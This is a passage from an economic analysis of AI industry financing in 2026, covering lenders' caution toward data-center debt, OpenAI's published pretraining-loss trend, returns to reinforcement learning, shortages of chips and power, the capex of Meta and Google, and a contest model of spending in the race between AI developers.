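Epoch AI reasoned that if investors would lend so much on the promises of a company with $9 billion in revenue, they should lend far more as developers grew. It noted that much of the financing was arranged early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This timing is less true of the chip deal, which makes up about 70% of the debt. Tan was still hesitating in March, and by the time the deal closed in June, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion and the company had just raised $65 billion from investors.

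Lenders also grew more fearful. In December 2025, they were eager to fund data centers, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025), though the investor Howard Marks was already warning that a glut could bankrupt some owners. By mid-October 2026, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing "fear and exasperation" among lenders.

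By then, worldwide AI debt issuance had fallen sharply since June. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that JPMorgan was tightening credit and that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus had come under stress. Bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest cloud companies that specialize in AI, were trading at yields above 15%.

金融界 reported in late October that the cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default had jumped to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers, as had the cost for SpaceX and Oracle. That is bad for the holders of A2, who rely on Broadcom's promise. Reuters found in November that lenders were demanding stricter terms even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to a secondhand account in The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

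Hyperscalers need outside money too. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that capex will take nearly all the cash their operations generate that year. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses bring in. His total looks low, since the four may spend nearly that much in 2026 and 2027 alone.

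Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers to spend about $200 billion more cash in 2027 than they take in, and to return to a surplus by 2029. He manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of the hyperscalers' debt. He thinks their borrowing is less alarming than it looks, because their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. But these earnings leave out the cost of replacing equipment, and many of the new servers last only about six years.

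The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) quotes the Bank calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers could be exposed to slightly more than $4 trillion of obligations, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Some of the guarantees may never cost anything, but one failure could trigger several at once.

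Share prices also fell. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers. After another bad day on December 4, the index was only slightly lower than a month before, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Falls of this size make raising money more expensive but don't prevent it. A company whose shares have lost 12% must issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

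Strong companies could still raise tens of billions of dollars. Around the start of November, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares and Oracle said it would raise $20 billion, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic's record IPO came two weeks after the Nasdaq's plunge.

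OpenAI had less success. Ma reports that the company set out to raise $30 billion, received commitments for about $11 billion and cut its target to $20 billion.

As of early December, Epoch AI's conclusion still holds for Anthropic, but it is doubtful for OpenAI and wrong for many neoclouds. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reports that S&P expects investors to meet the industry's financing needs in 2027, with weaker borrowers paying more or losing access to financing sooner. Financing problems at weaker companies can still affect stronger ones, because some of Anthropic's compute contracts take effect only if the supplier finds financing.

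### Do lenders turn away good projects or avoid bad ones?

People who call capital the bottleneck may mean that lenders are refusing money to projects that would earn more than they cost, which economists call credit rationing. Or they may mean that lenders are charging a fair price for a real risk of not being repaid. Of the two, only rationing causes underinvestment, at least by the standard of private profit, even if fair pricing stops many projects.

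Higher interest rates alone would rarely stop a good chip purchase. The table below shows the yearly payments on Anthropic's chip and building loans at different rates, assuming the chip loans take five years to repay and the building loans take 20.

| Interest rate | Chips ($34.5 billion) | Buildings ($15.2 billion) | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | $8.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $9.4 billion |
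| 8.5% | $8.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 15% | $10.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

Even CoreWeave's 15% interest rate would raise the total by only about a third, because most of each payment on the chips repays the purchase price. Anthropic seems to have paid two to three times the usual price for short-term compute in 2026. A developer in that position would borrow at 15% if the chips arrived in time. High interest rates therefore can't explain much underinvestment, though lenders refusing to lend might.

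There is some evidence that lenders are refusing loans. Ma cites a large European bank that has nearly reached the limit of what it can lend to technology, media and telecom companies. Such a limit applies regardless of a project's quality. 金融界 reports that bankers also have more trouble passing the risk of AI loans on to insurers and other investors. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data center bonds rose from below 5% to almost 7% during 2026. Bank analysts warn that new bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%. Lenders who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones may refuse a loan rather than charge more for it, because high rates tend to attract the borrowers most willing to gamble.

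Who backs a project can also matter more to lenders than the project itself. In a panel discussion that The Information published as sponsored content, an executive of the neocloud Nebius said the company could borrow on Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any capacity Nebius couldn't sell. A smaller company with an equally good data center but no such customer may be unable to borrow at all.

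On the other hand, money is not scarce in general. Brill reports that companies with good credit ratings still borrow at rates less than 0.8 percentage points above the US government's. If AI companies had used up the world's savings, that gap should have widened for everyone. Lenders are cautious about AI in particular, and Brill says they now want faster repayment, finished buildings and stronger leases.

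The rates they charge are also consistent with plausible risks. Suppose investors want to earn 5.75% on average and would lose everything in a default. An 8.5% loan earns them that if the chance of default is 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. That risk is plausible for Anthropic, which could have trouble paying its bills if its revenue halved. At 15%, lenders who would lose half their money in a default earn the same 5.75% if 16% of borrowers default each year. Mills reports that the research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Some will be taken over without losses to lenders, but a 15% rate still doesn't look unreasonable.

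Lenders can also be wrong about the future. Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it. Amodei expects the industry's revenue to reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030. If he is right, lenders are turning away good projects because they are too pessimistic, and AI developers invest too little even though lenders have plenty of money and charge what they think is a fair price.

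A very large prize has little effect on a lender's decision. Holders of tranche B share in the losses if Anthropic fails, but they earn the same 8.5% whether it just survives or gains control of the most advanced AI. Shareholders do share in the strategic value of success, so OpenAI's difficulty in selling shares is better evidence of doubt about the prize than CoreWeave's bond yields are. Even so, investors may have liked OpenAI's prospects and thought the shares too expensive.

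The fall looks more like lenders reacting to real risk than a general failure to fund good projects. Credit rationing probably holds back some neoclouds and smaller data center companies. But Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars whenever it tried in 2026, and shortages of chips and power were a more immediate obstacle.

### Why shared backers may want less racing

Many backers have money in several developers. Apollo and Blackstone are financing a platform that is meant to serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic as well as Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. A backer with money in several developers has less reason to pay for a race between them than one with a stake in only one company.

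In the earlier example, developers A and B compete for a lead worth $400 billion, and B spends $100 billion. If A raises its spending from $50 billion to $100 billion, its expected winnings rise by $67 billion, for a net gain of $17 billion. B's expected winnings fall by the same $67 billion. An investor who owns 10% of A alone gains $1.7 billion, but one who owns 10% of each company loses $5 billion, a tenth of the extra spending, because the lead is still worth $400 billion.

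More generally, let V be the value of the prize, and suppose each company's backers value a dollar of the rival's profit at λ dollars of their own company's. If A spends x and B spends y, A's backers want to maximize

V·x/(x + y) − x + λ[V·y/(x + y) − y]

B's backers face the same problem in reverse. When both spend the amount that is best for them, each company spends

x = (1 − λ)V/4

Each company spends $100 billion if nobody cares about the rival (λ = 0), and $50 billion if λ is 0.5. If the same people own equal shares of both companies (λ = 1), they want to spend as little as possible, because one of their companies wins either way. In reality, these shared owners would still want some spending, since compute also improves AI and expands the market.

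Lenders have similar reasons for restraint. A bank with loans to many data centers has to consider that one more could lower the rent the others can charge and the resale value of their chips. The bank may therefore sensibly refuse a new borrower even if the project would be profitable on its own. Apparent credit rationing may partly be the result of banks protecting their earlier loans.

Chip suppliers have the opposite interest. Broadcom sells more chips when Anthropic and OpenAI try to outspend each other, so it has a reason to keep both in the race, and its backstop helps do that. Broadcom stops benefiting only when the expected cost of its guarantees exceeds the profit on the extra sales. Shareholders who would prefer less competitive spending have limited power to stop it at Anthropic, where the founders largely keep control.

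## OpenAI's pretraining record: what more money buys

A developer that can raise money still needs something worth spending it on. Amodei defended Anthropic's budget partly by arguing that each extra dollar spent on training achieves less than the one before. Outsiders knew little about how much less until November 2026, when OpenAI published how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Their predictions improved slowly from 2022 through 2025, then about seven times as fast starting in early 2026.

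### How quickly returns diminish

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Researchers call its average error the loss, or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

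Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. The reducible part falls as a power of compute:

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the pretraining compute, E the unavoidable loss and k a constant. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent α of about 0.05. They treated the whole loss as reducible (E = 0), which later researchers usually don't.

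| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.7% |
| 2 times | 3.4% |
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

In Amodei's example of a developer with $100 billion of compute, weak customer demand leaves $70 billion for research instead of $50 billion. That 1.4-fold increase cuts the model's prediction loss by 1.7%, which supports his point that the last dollars spent on research improve prediction only slightly.

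Suppose the yearly value of research compute x rises with its logarithm, V(x) = v ln x. Under the marginal rule, the developer should spend until v/x = 1, so the best budget is v. A budget of $50 billion is right if each doubling of research compute is worth about $35 billion a year. Spending an extra $20 billion, for a total of $70 billion, would then bring in only $17 billion more. But if a doubling is worth $350 billion, the best budget is $500 billion. Even with logarithmic returns, the best budget rises in proportion to the value of research compute, so Amodei's argument justifies stopping at $50 billion only if a better model is worth fairly little. His forecasts of trillions in revenue suggest it is worth more, though the risk of bankruptcy or a shortage of chips could still limit his spending.

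### Why a small gain in prediction can be worth a lot

OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), show only a small difference in loss between an ordinary chatbot and a research mathematician. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model or level |
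|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

An increase from 40% to 47% looks small partly because it is an average. Much of any text is easy for both models to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing bracket in a line of code. The better model gains mainly on the hard tokens, which are often the most important.

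Gains also multiply over a long piece of work. If the two models differ by 0.15 on each token, the better one gives a correct passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times as high. Customers care about finished tasks, where gains multiply in a similar way. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, and some jobs that nobody would have given it become worth paying for.

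Loss is only a loose guide to a model's usefulness, however. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore estimate how much another $10 billion will reduce loss but have little idea what customers will pay for the result.

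### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a step toward shared safety standards, although they show competitors where OpenAI stands. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text, which came from its own code and had been kept out of their training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for a change in the trend by fitting two straight lines to the results. They left out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

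Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

Three things could distort the trend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. The test also used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are.

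The objection about code is probably the least serious. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 models that anyone can download on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three kinds of text gave similar results. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, though the change is less clear. Anthropic used different text, so the two companies' numbers aren't comparable, but a similar bend at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's is purely an artifact.

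### More compute or better methods?

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, where Raschka would like to see the compute used to train each model. Without those compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can work out what a dollar of pretraining bought. The scaling law gives only a very wide range. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) contains a widely used fit that implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible loss. The table below compares this exponent with the older one, and two of its rows assume that 0.4 of the loss is unavoidable.

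| Exponent | Unavoidable loss | Extra compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Yearly fall from 0.9 if compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 37 times | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | About 1,000 times | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 10 times | 0.09 |

OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its spending on compute is now growing threefold a year. At those rates, compute grows about 48-fold from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026. If pretraining had kept its share of compute, compute alone could explain all of the improvement since GPT-4 under two of the three sets of assumptions. Under the third (the middle row), OpenAI must also have found much better methods.

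The yearly pace is more informative. METR found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Under any of the assumptions above, quadrupling pretraining compute every year should have lowered the loss at a rate between those two. OpenAI apparently gained less from pretraining before 2026 than its growing compute should have provided, and has gained more since.

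A simple explanation is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says it is widely known in the field that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date matches the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI could then apply its fixes to several larger runs in quick succession because it already had the compute.

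If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration is mostly temporary. The other possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. OpenAI says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The next few models should help distinguish these explanations. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. With the exponent of 0.05, no unavoidable loss and no better methods, the same reduction would take seven times the compute, or about 21 months with compute tripling each year.

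According to gw, OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and was spending heavily, but for two years it couldn't turn the money into lower loss. This complicates the case that leading developers spend too little, because a bigger budget might have bought larger versions of runs that weren't working.

### The returns to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's products improved a great deal during those flat years. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL hardly affects the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which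 combines results from many tests. At the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, that 22-point gain equals about 16 months of progress.

RL doesn't account for all 22 points. Models like o3 also use more compute to answer each question, which makes them more expensive to run. Epoch AI found that heavier RL, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, just as progress sped up. Progress did not speed up on one of the four measures Epoch checked, a set of programming tests in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. RL may have helped less with that kind of work, which developers hadn't trained their models to do.

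Ivanov's broader estimate is that about half of the best downloadable models' progress from January 2025 to July 2026 came from something other than pretraining. He fitted a line that predicts the ECI score of each of his 19 models from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the best downloadable models' yearly progress (plausible range 35% to 75%). The companies that make these models have less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the share may differ at the frontier.

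Scaling up RL was cheap at first because spending on it started so low. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. Once RL takes half, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. Amodei told Patel that returns to RL are also logarithmic, so each tenfold increase brings a roughly similar gain at ten times the price of the last, and a company that started late missed the cheap early gains.

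Anthropic may have been that company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI tools that help its researchers. nostalgebraist suspects it was a one-time gain from large-scale RL, which OpenAI had got a year earlier. The data are sparse, but each company's pace roughly doubled once, whereas a growing contribution from AI tools should make the pace keep rising.

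The sevenfold faster fall in loss during 2026 has so far had less visible effect than RL did, and progress has not sped up by anything close to the same factor. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use many tokens of reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much they relied on this ability and how much on pretraining. Better pretraining may still help later, since RL builds on the pretrained model.

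### What researchers and experiments add

Better data and training recipes can replace compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much compute, or nearly a doubling every year. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a 44-fold gain cuts the loss by 17%.

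These models were tiny. The largest used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier training run. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which have capacity for almost any data. New training recipes probably matter more for them, because the recipes' main benefit was to make large runs possible. Without them, training on huge clusters becomes unstable or runs out of memory. If so, the value of additional compute depends on research.

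Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in a small run and more as compute grows. In his made-up example, a design that activates only part of the network for each token saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer that tests only on small models would discard such a design. To find these improvements, it needs large experiments, most of which will fail, on chips that could be serving customers.

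### When money can't buy more chips

A developer that decides to buy more compute has to wait for it. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. A small order can use empty space in an existing data center. A larger one needs a new building, a still larger one needs new power plants and transmission lines, and the largest need new chip factories.

The table shows how longer waits affect growth in two cases, one where a developer orders each tenfold expansion only after the last has arrived and one where it keeps quadrupling its compute every year.

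| Lead time | Yearly growth if it waits before reordering | Order needed now to keep quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 4 times today's compute |
| 2 years | 3.2-fold | 16 times |
| 3 years | 2.2-fold | 64 times |

A developer that waits for evidence before ordering compute grows more slowly, even when it has plenty of money. If it doesn't wait, it has to commit to 64 times today's compute based on a three-year forecast, which is the kind of bet Anthropic's solvency rule forbids.

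In 2026, several inputs to AI computing were scarce at once. Only three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a new factory takes about two years to build. Packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, needs specialized production lines, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC owns most of them. Data centers in some regions wait years for a grid connection, so developers have installed their own gas turbines.

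A data center needs all these things together, so the scarcest one limits how much can be built. Suppose the world has enough processors for 50 gigawatts of new capacity, packaging for 40, memory for 35 and power for 45. It can complete only 35 gigawatts. More memory could raise the total to 40, but another $20 billion for power plants would add nothing that year.

When supply is fixed, what a developer's money buys also depends on how much other buyers spend. If buyers spend fixed budgets on 40 gigawatts, the price per gigawatt is their total spending divided by 40, and each buyer's share of the gigawatts equals its share of the spending. In the next example, developers A and B start with $100 billion each, and all other buyers together have $200 billion.

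| Who doubles their budget | Price per gigawatt | A gets | B gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 billion | 10 GW | 10 GW | 20 GW |
| A | $12.5 billion | 16 GW | 8 GW | 16 GW |
| A and B | $15 billion | 13.3 GW | 13.3 GW | 13.3 GW |
| Everybody | $20 billion | 10 GW | 10 GW | 20 GW |

If A alone spends another $100 billion, it takes six gigawatts from other buyers, at an effective price of nearly $17 billion per gigawatt. That might still be the right decision for A. But if every buyer doubles its spending, none of them gets more capacity, and the extra $400 billion goes to suppliers. Whether Anthropic should have spent more in 2026 is therefore a separate question from whether the whole industry should have.

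In practice, supply grows somewhat when prices rise. If a 10% higher price adds only about 1% more capacity within a year, doubling every budget raises prices by 88% and capacity by 7%. Given several years, suppliers can build factories. If a 10% higher price then adds 10% more capacity, the same doubling raises both prices and capacity by 41%. Money spent now still affects capacity in 2029, provided suppliers believe the demand will last.

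### Which spending could have been too low

The case for bigger pretraining budgets is weak, at least for OpenAI before 2026. Its models' pretraining loss fell more slowly than its growing compute should have allowed, so a shortage of money for chips probably wasn't what held pretraining back. The case is stronger for Anthropic, which ran short of compute, but most of the additional chips in 2026 would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

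Researchers look cheap compared with the compute they use. A team of 100 researchers at $5 million each costs $500 million a year. For a developer with $50 billion of research compute, the team pays for itself if it makes that compute 1% more productive. But rivals copy good ideas, which lowers the return to the company that paid for them. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a developer that raises salaries mostly draws them away from other developers. Training new researchers or giving existing ones better tools increases the total amount of research.

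Large experiments have a similar advantage, and developers had good reason to neglect them. A company that is turning customers away can see the revenue it loses to an experiment, but not what it loses by discarding an idea that would have worked at full scale. Such mistakes seem to have set both companies back. OpenAI seems to have gone two years without fixing its pretraining, and Anthropic may have come to large-scale RL a year late. Both might have done better by putting some of the same compute into the method they were neglecting.

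Early orders to suppliers are the clearest candidate for more spending. At the prices Dylan Patel gave, a developer that has reserved a gigawatt saves at least $10 billion in a year of shortage. If a reservation costs $2 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of needing it is above 20%. Prepayments can also add to total capacity as well as reserve a share of it, because they let memory makers and power companies expand without bearing all the risk of a glut.

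Developers had to place those orders in 2024 and 2025 to relieve the shortage of 2026. They have since signed far larger contracts, and at the start of December servers were reportedly going unsold and rents were falling, so reserving even more capacity is no longer clearly a bargain.

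## Meta and Google: spending for fear of falling behind

Google and Meta placed very large orders in 2024 and 2025, and their chief executives said publicly that they would rather build too much than too little. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked whether the cloud companies might have too much capacity by the following year. Sundar Pichai answered that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He explained that any extra equipment would last a long time and that Google could use it across its business.

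Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be unprepared for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

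Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds for the early date and superintelligence comes late, and loses L if it builds for the late date and superintelligence comes early. If p is the chance of early arrival, building early is right when

pL > (1 − p) × $200 billion

L has to be more than $200 billion if p is 50%, and more than $1.8 trillion if p is 10%. Zuckerberg therefore doesn't need to be confident about the date, as long as he thinks trillions of dollars are at stake. Amodei faces the same choice but has less room for error, because a $200 billion mistake equals about nine months of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter rate in 2026, and almost three years of Anthropic's.

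Zuckerberg also thought an AI bubble was "quite possible". In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he says that builders of railroads and fiber-optic networks borrowed too much, and that many failed when demand fell short for a couple of years, which let others buy their assets cheaply. This history gives Meta a reason to keep some cash in reserve, which weakens his case for building as fast as possible.

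His best-known spending figure is not very informative. At a White House dinner that month, he said Meta would invest "at least $600 billion through 2028" in the United States. A live microphone then caught him telling President Trump that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Meta's finance chief later said that the figure covered all the company's US investment plans, including business operations.

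### What the two companies spent

Alphabet's capex was $13.2 billion in the quarter Pichai was discussing, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network. By the third quarter of 2026, it was $51.4 billion, an average increase of more than 80% a year. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was 121% of Alphabet's operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the figures for Meta.

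| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $64.6 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Capex | $34.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 54% | 40% |
| Free cash flow (cash left after capex) | −$2.1 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, almost double its 2025 total. It said it would move money from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI and create a new class of stock. It planned to sell $95 billion of shares, enough to pay for about eight months of capital expenditure.

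### What they got for it

Events have so far supported Pichai. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue at $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and its operating profit at $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion. The glut the analyst had asked about did not arrive in 2025, and by 2026 developers were paying high prices for late capacity.

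Google's models are also at or near the top. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60 in mid-November, just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google held the top three places in the week of November 16 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

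Meta started further behind. Zuckerberg told Sources in 2025 that the company had not been on track to reach the frontier, so he built a small new lab and gave it, by his account, far more compute per researcher than any rival had. Meta AI Research's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that 14 months of rebuilding led to two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained both at Prometheus, a data center of about one gigawatt. Data centers of that size typically cost about $38 billion.

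Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, called its new models "true frontier models" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Results from independent tests are more mixed. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) covers an earlier Meta model, and *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) covers the October launch. Artificial Analysis then replaced several of the tests in its index, so scores from before and after October 27 are not comparable.

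| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | Intelligence Index, old version | 62, third |
| October 13 | Muse Wonder Full | Intelligence Index, old version | 56, tied for second |
| October 27 | Muse Wonder Full | Intelligence Index, new version | Below the top six |
| November 9 | Muse Wonder | Intelligence Index, new version | 44 |
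| November 16–22 | Muse Wonder | Arena votes | Fourth |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model 58 points on the new index and noted that most of the index now used private data. Meta's lower rank could mean that its models had done unusually well on public tests, whose questions developers can study. This is only a suspicion, because the new index also includes different subjects. Muse Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests.

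Muse Wonder was also expensive to run for its score, at $6.95 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. The smaller Muse Ember scored 36 for 14 cents, less than any other model that did as well. A cheap model may be worth more than the highest score to a company that wants to offer AI to billions of people.

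Meta's spending thus quickly returned it to the group just behind the leaders but did not put it ahead, even though its capex in the third quarter was three and a half times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. That comparison exaggerates Meta's effort, because Meta uses much of its equipment for other work. Its frontier division had slightly less compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

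Investors gave both companies reasons to slow down. In July, Alphabet beat expectations for revenue and earnings, but its shares fell more than 3% after hours when it raised its capex plans, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026). Its shares fell much further in October, but that is less clear evidence because Alphabet also missed forecasts for revenue, earnings and free cash flow that quarter, as 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) reports. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in the hours after its results but were down 3% by the next morning, which Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributes to its capex plans. But Meta had only raised the bottom of its capex range by $5 billion, and a judge had ordered it to pay $25 billion in an unrelated privacy case the same day.

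### A race for a fixed prize

Economists study such races with a contest model, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a fixed prize and nobody gets their spending back. The usual version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how people compete for political favors. In it, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in the earlier example of developers A and B.

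If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend S, and the prize is worth V, its expected profit is

V·x/(x + S) − x

By the marginal rule, its best level of spending is where

V·S/(x + S)² = 1

If there are n equal rivals, S is (n − 1)x, so each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

The table shows the results for a prize of $10 trillion.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit for each |
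|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3 | $2.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 5 | $1.6 trillion | $8 trillion | $400 billion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | $9 trillion | $100 billion |

With more rivals, each spends less, but their total spending is a larger share of the prize. Five rivals, about as many as there are leading developers, would together spend $8 trillion competing for a $10 trillion prize.

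If all five halved their budgets, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and their expected profits would triple. But no firm would want to cut its budget first.
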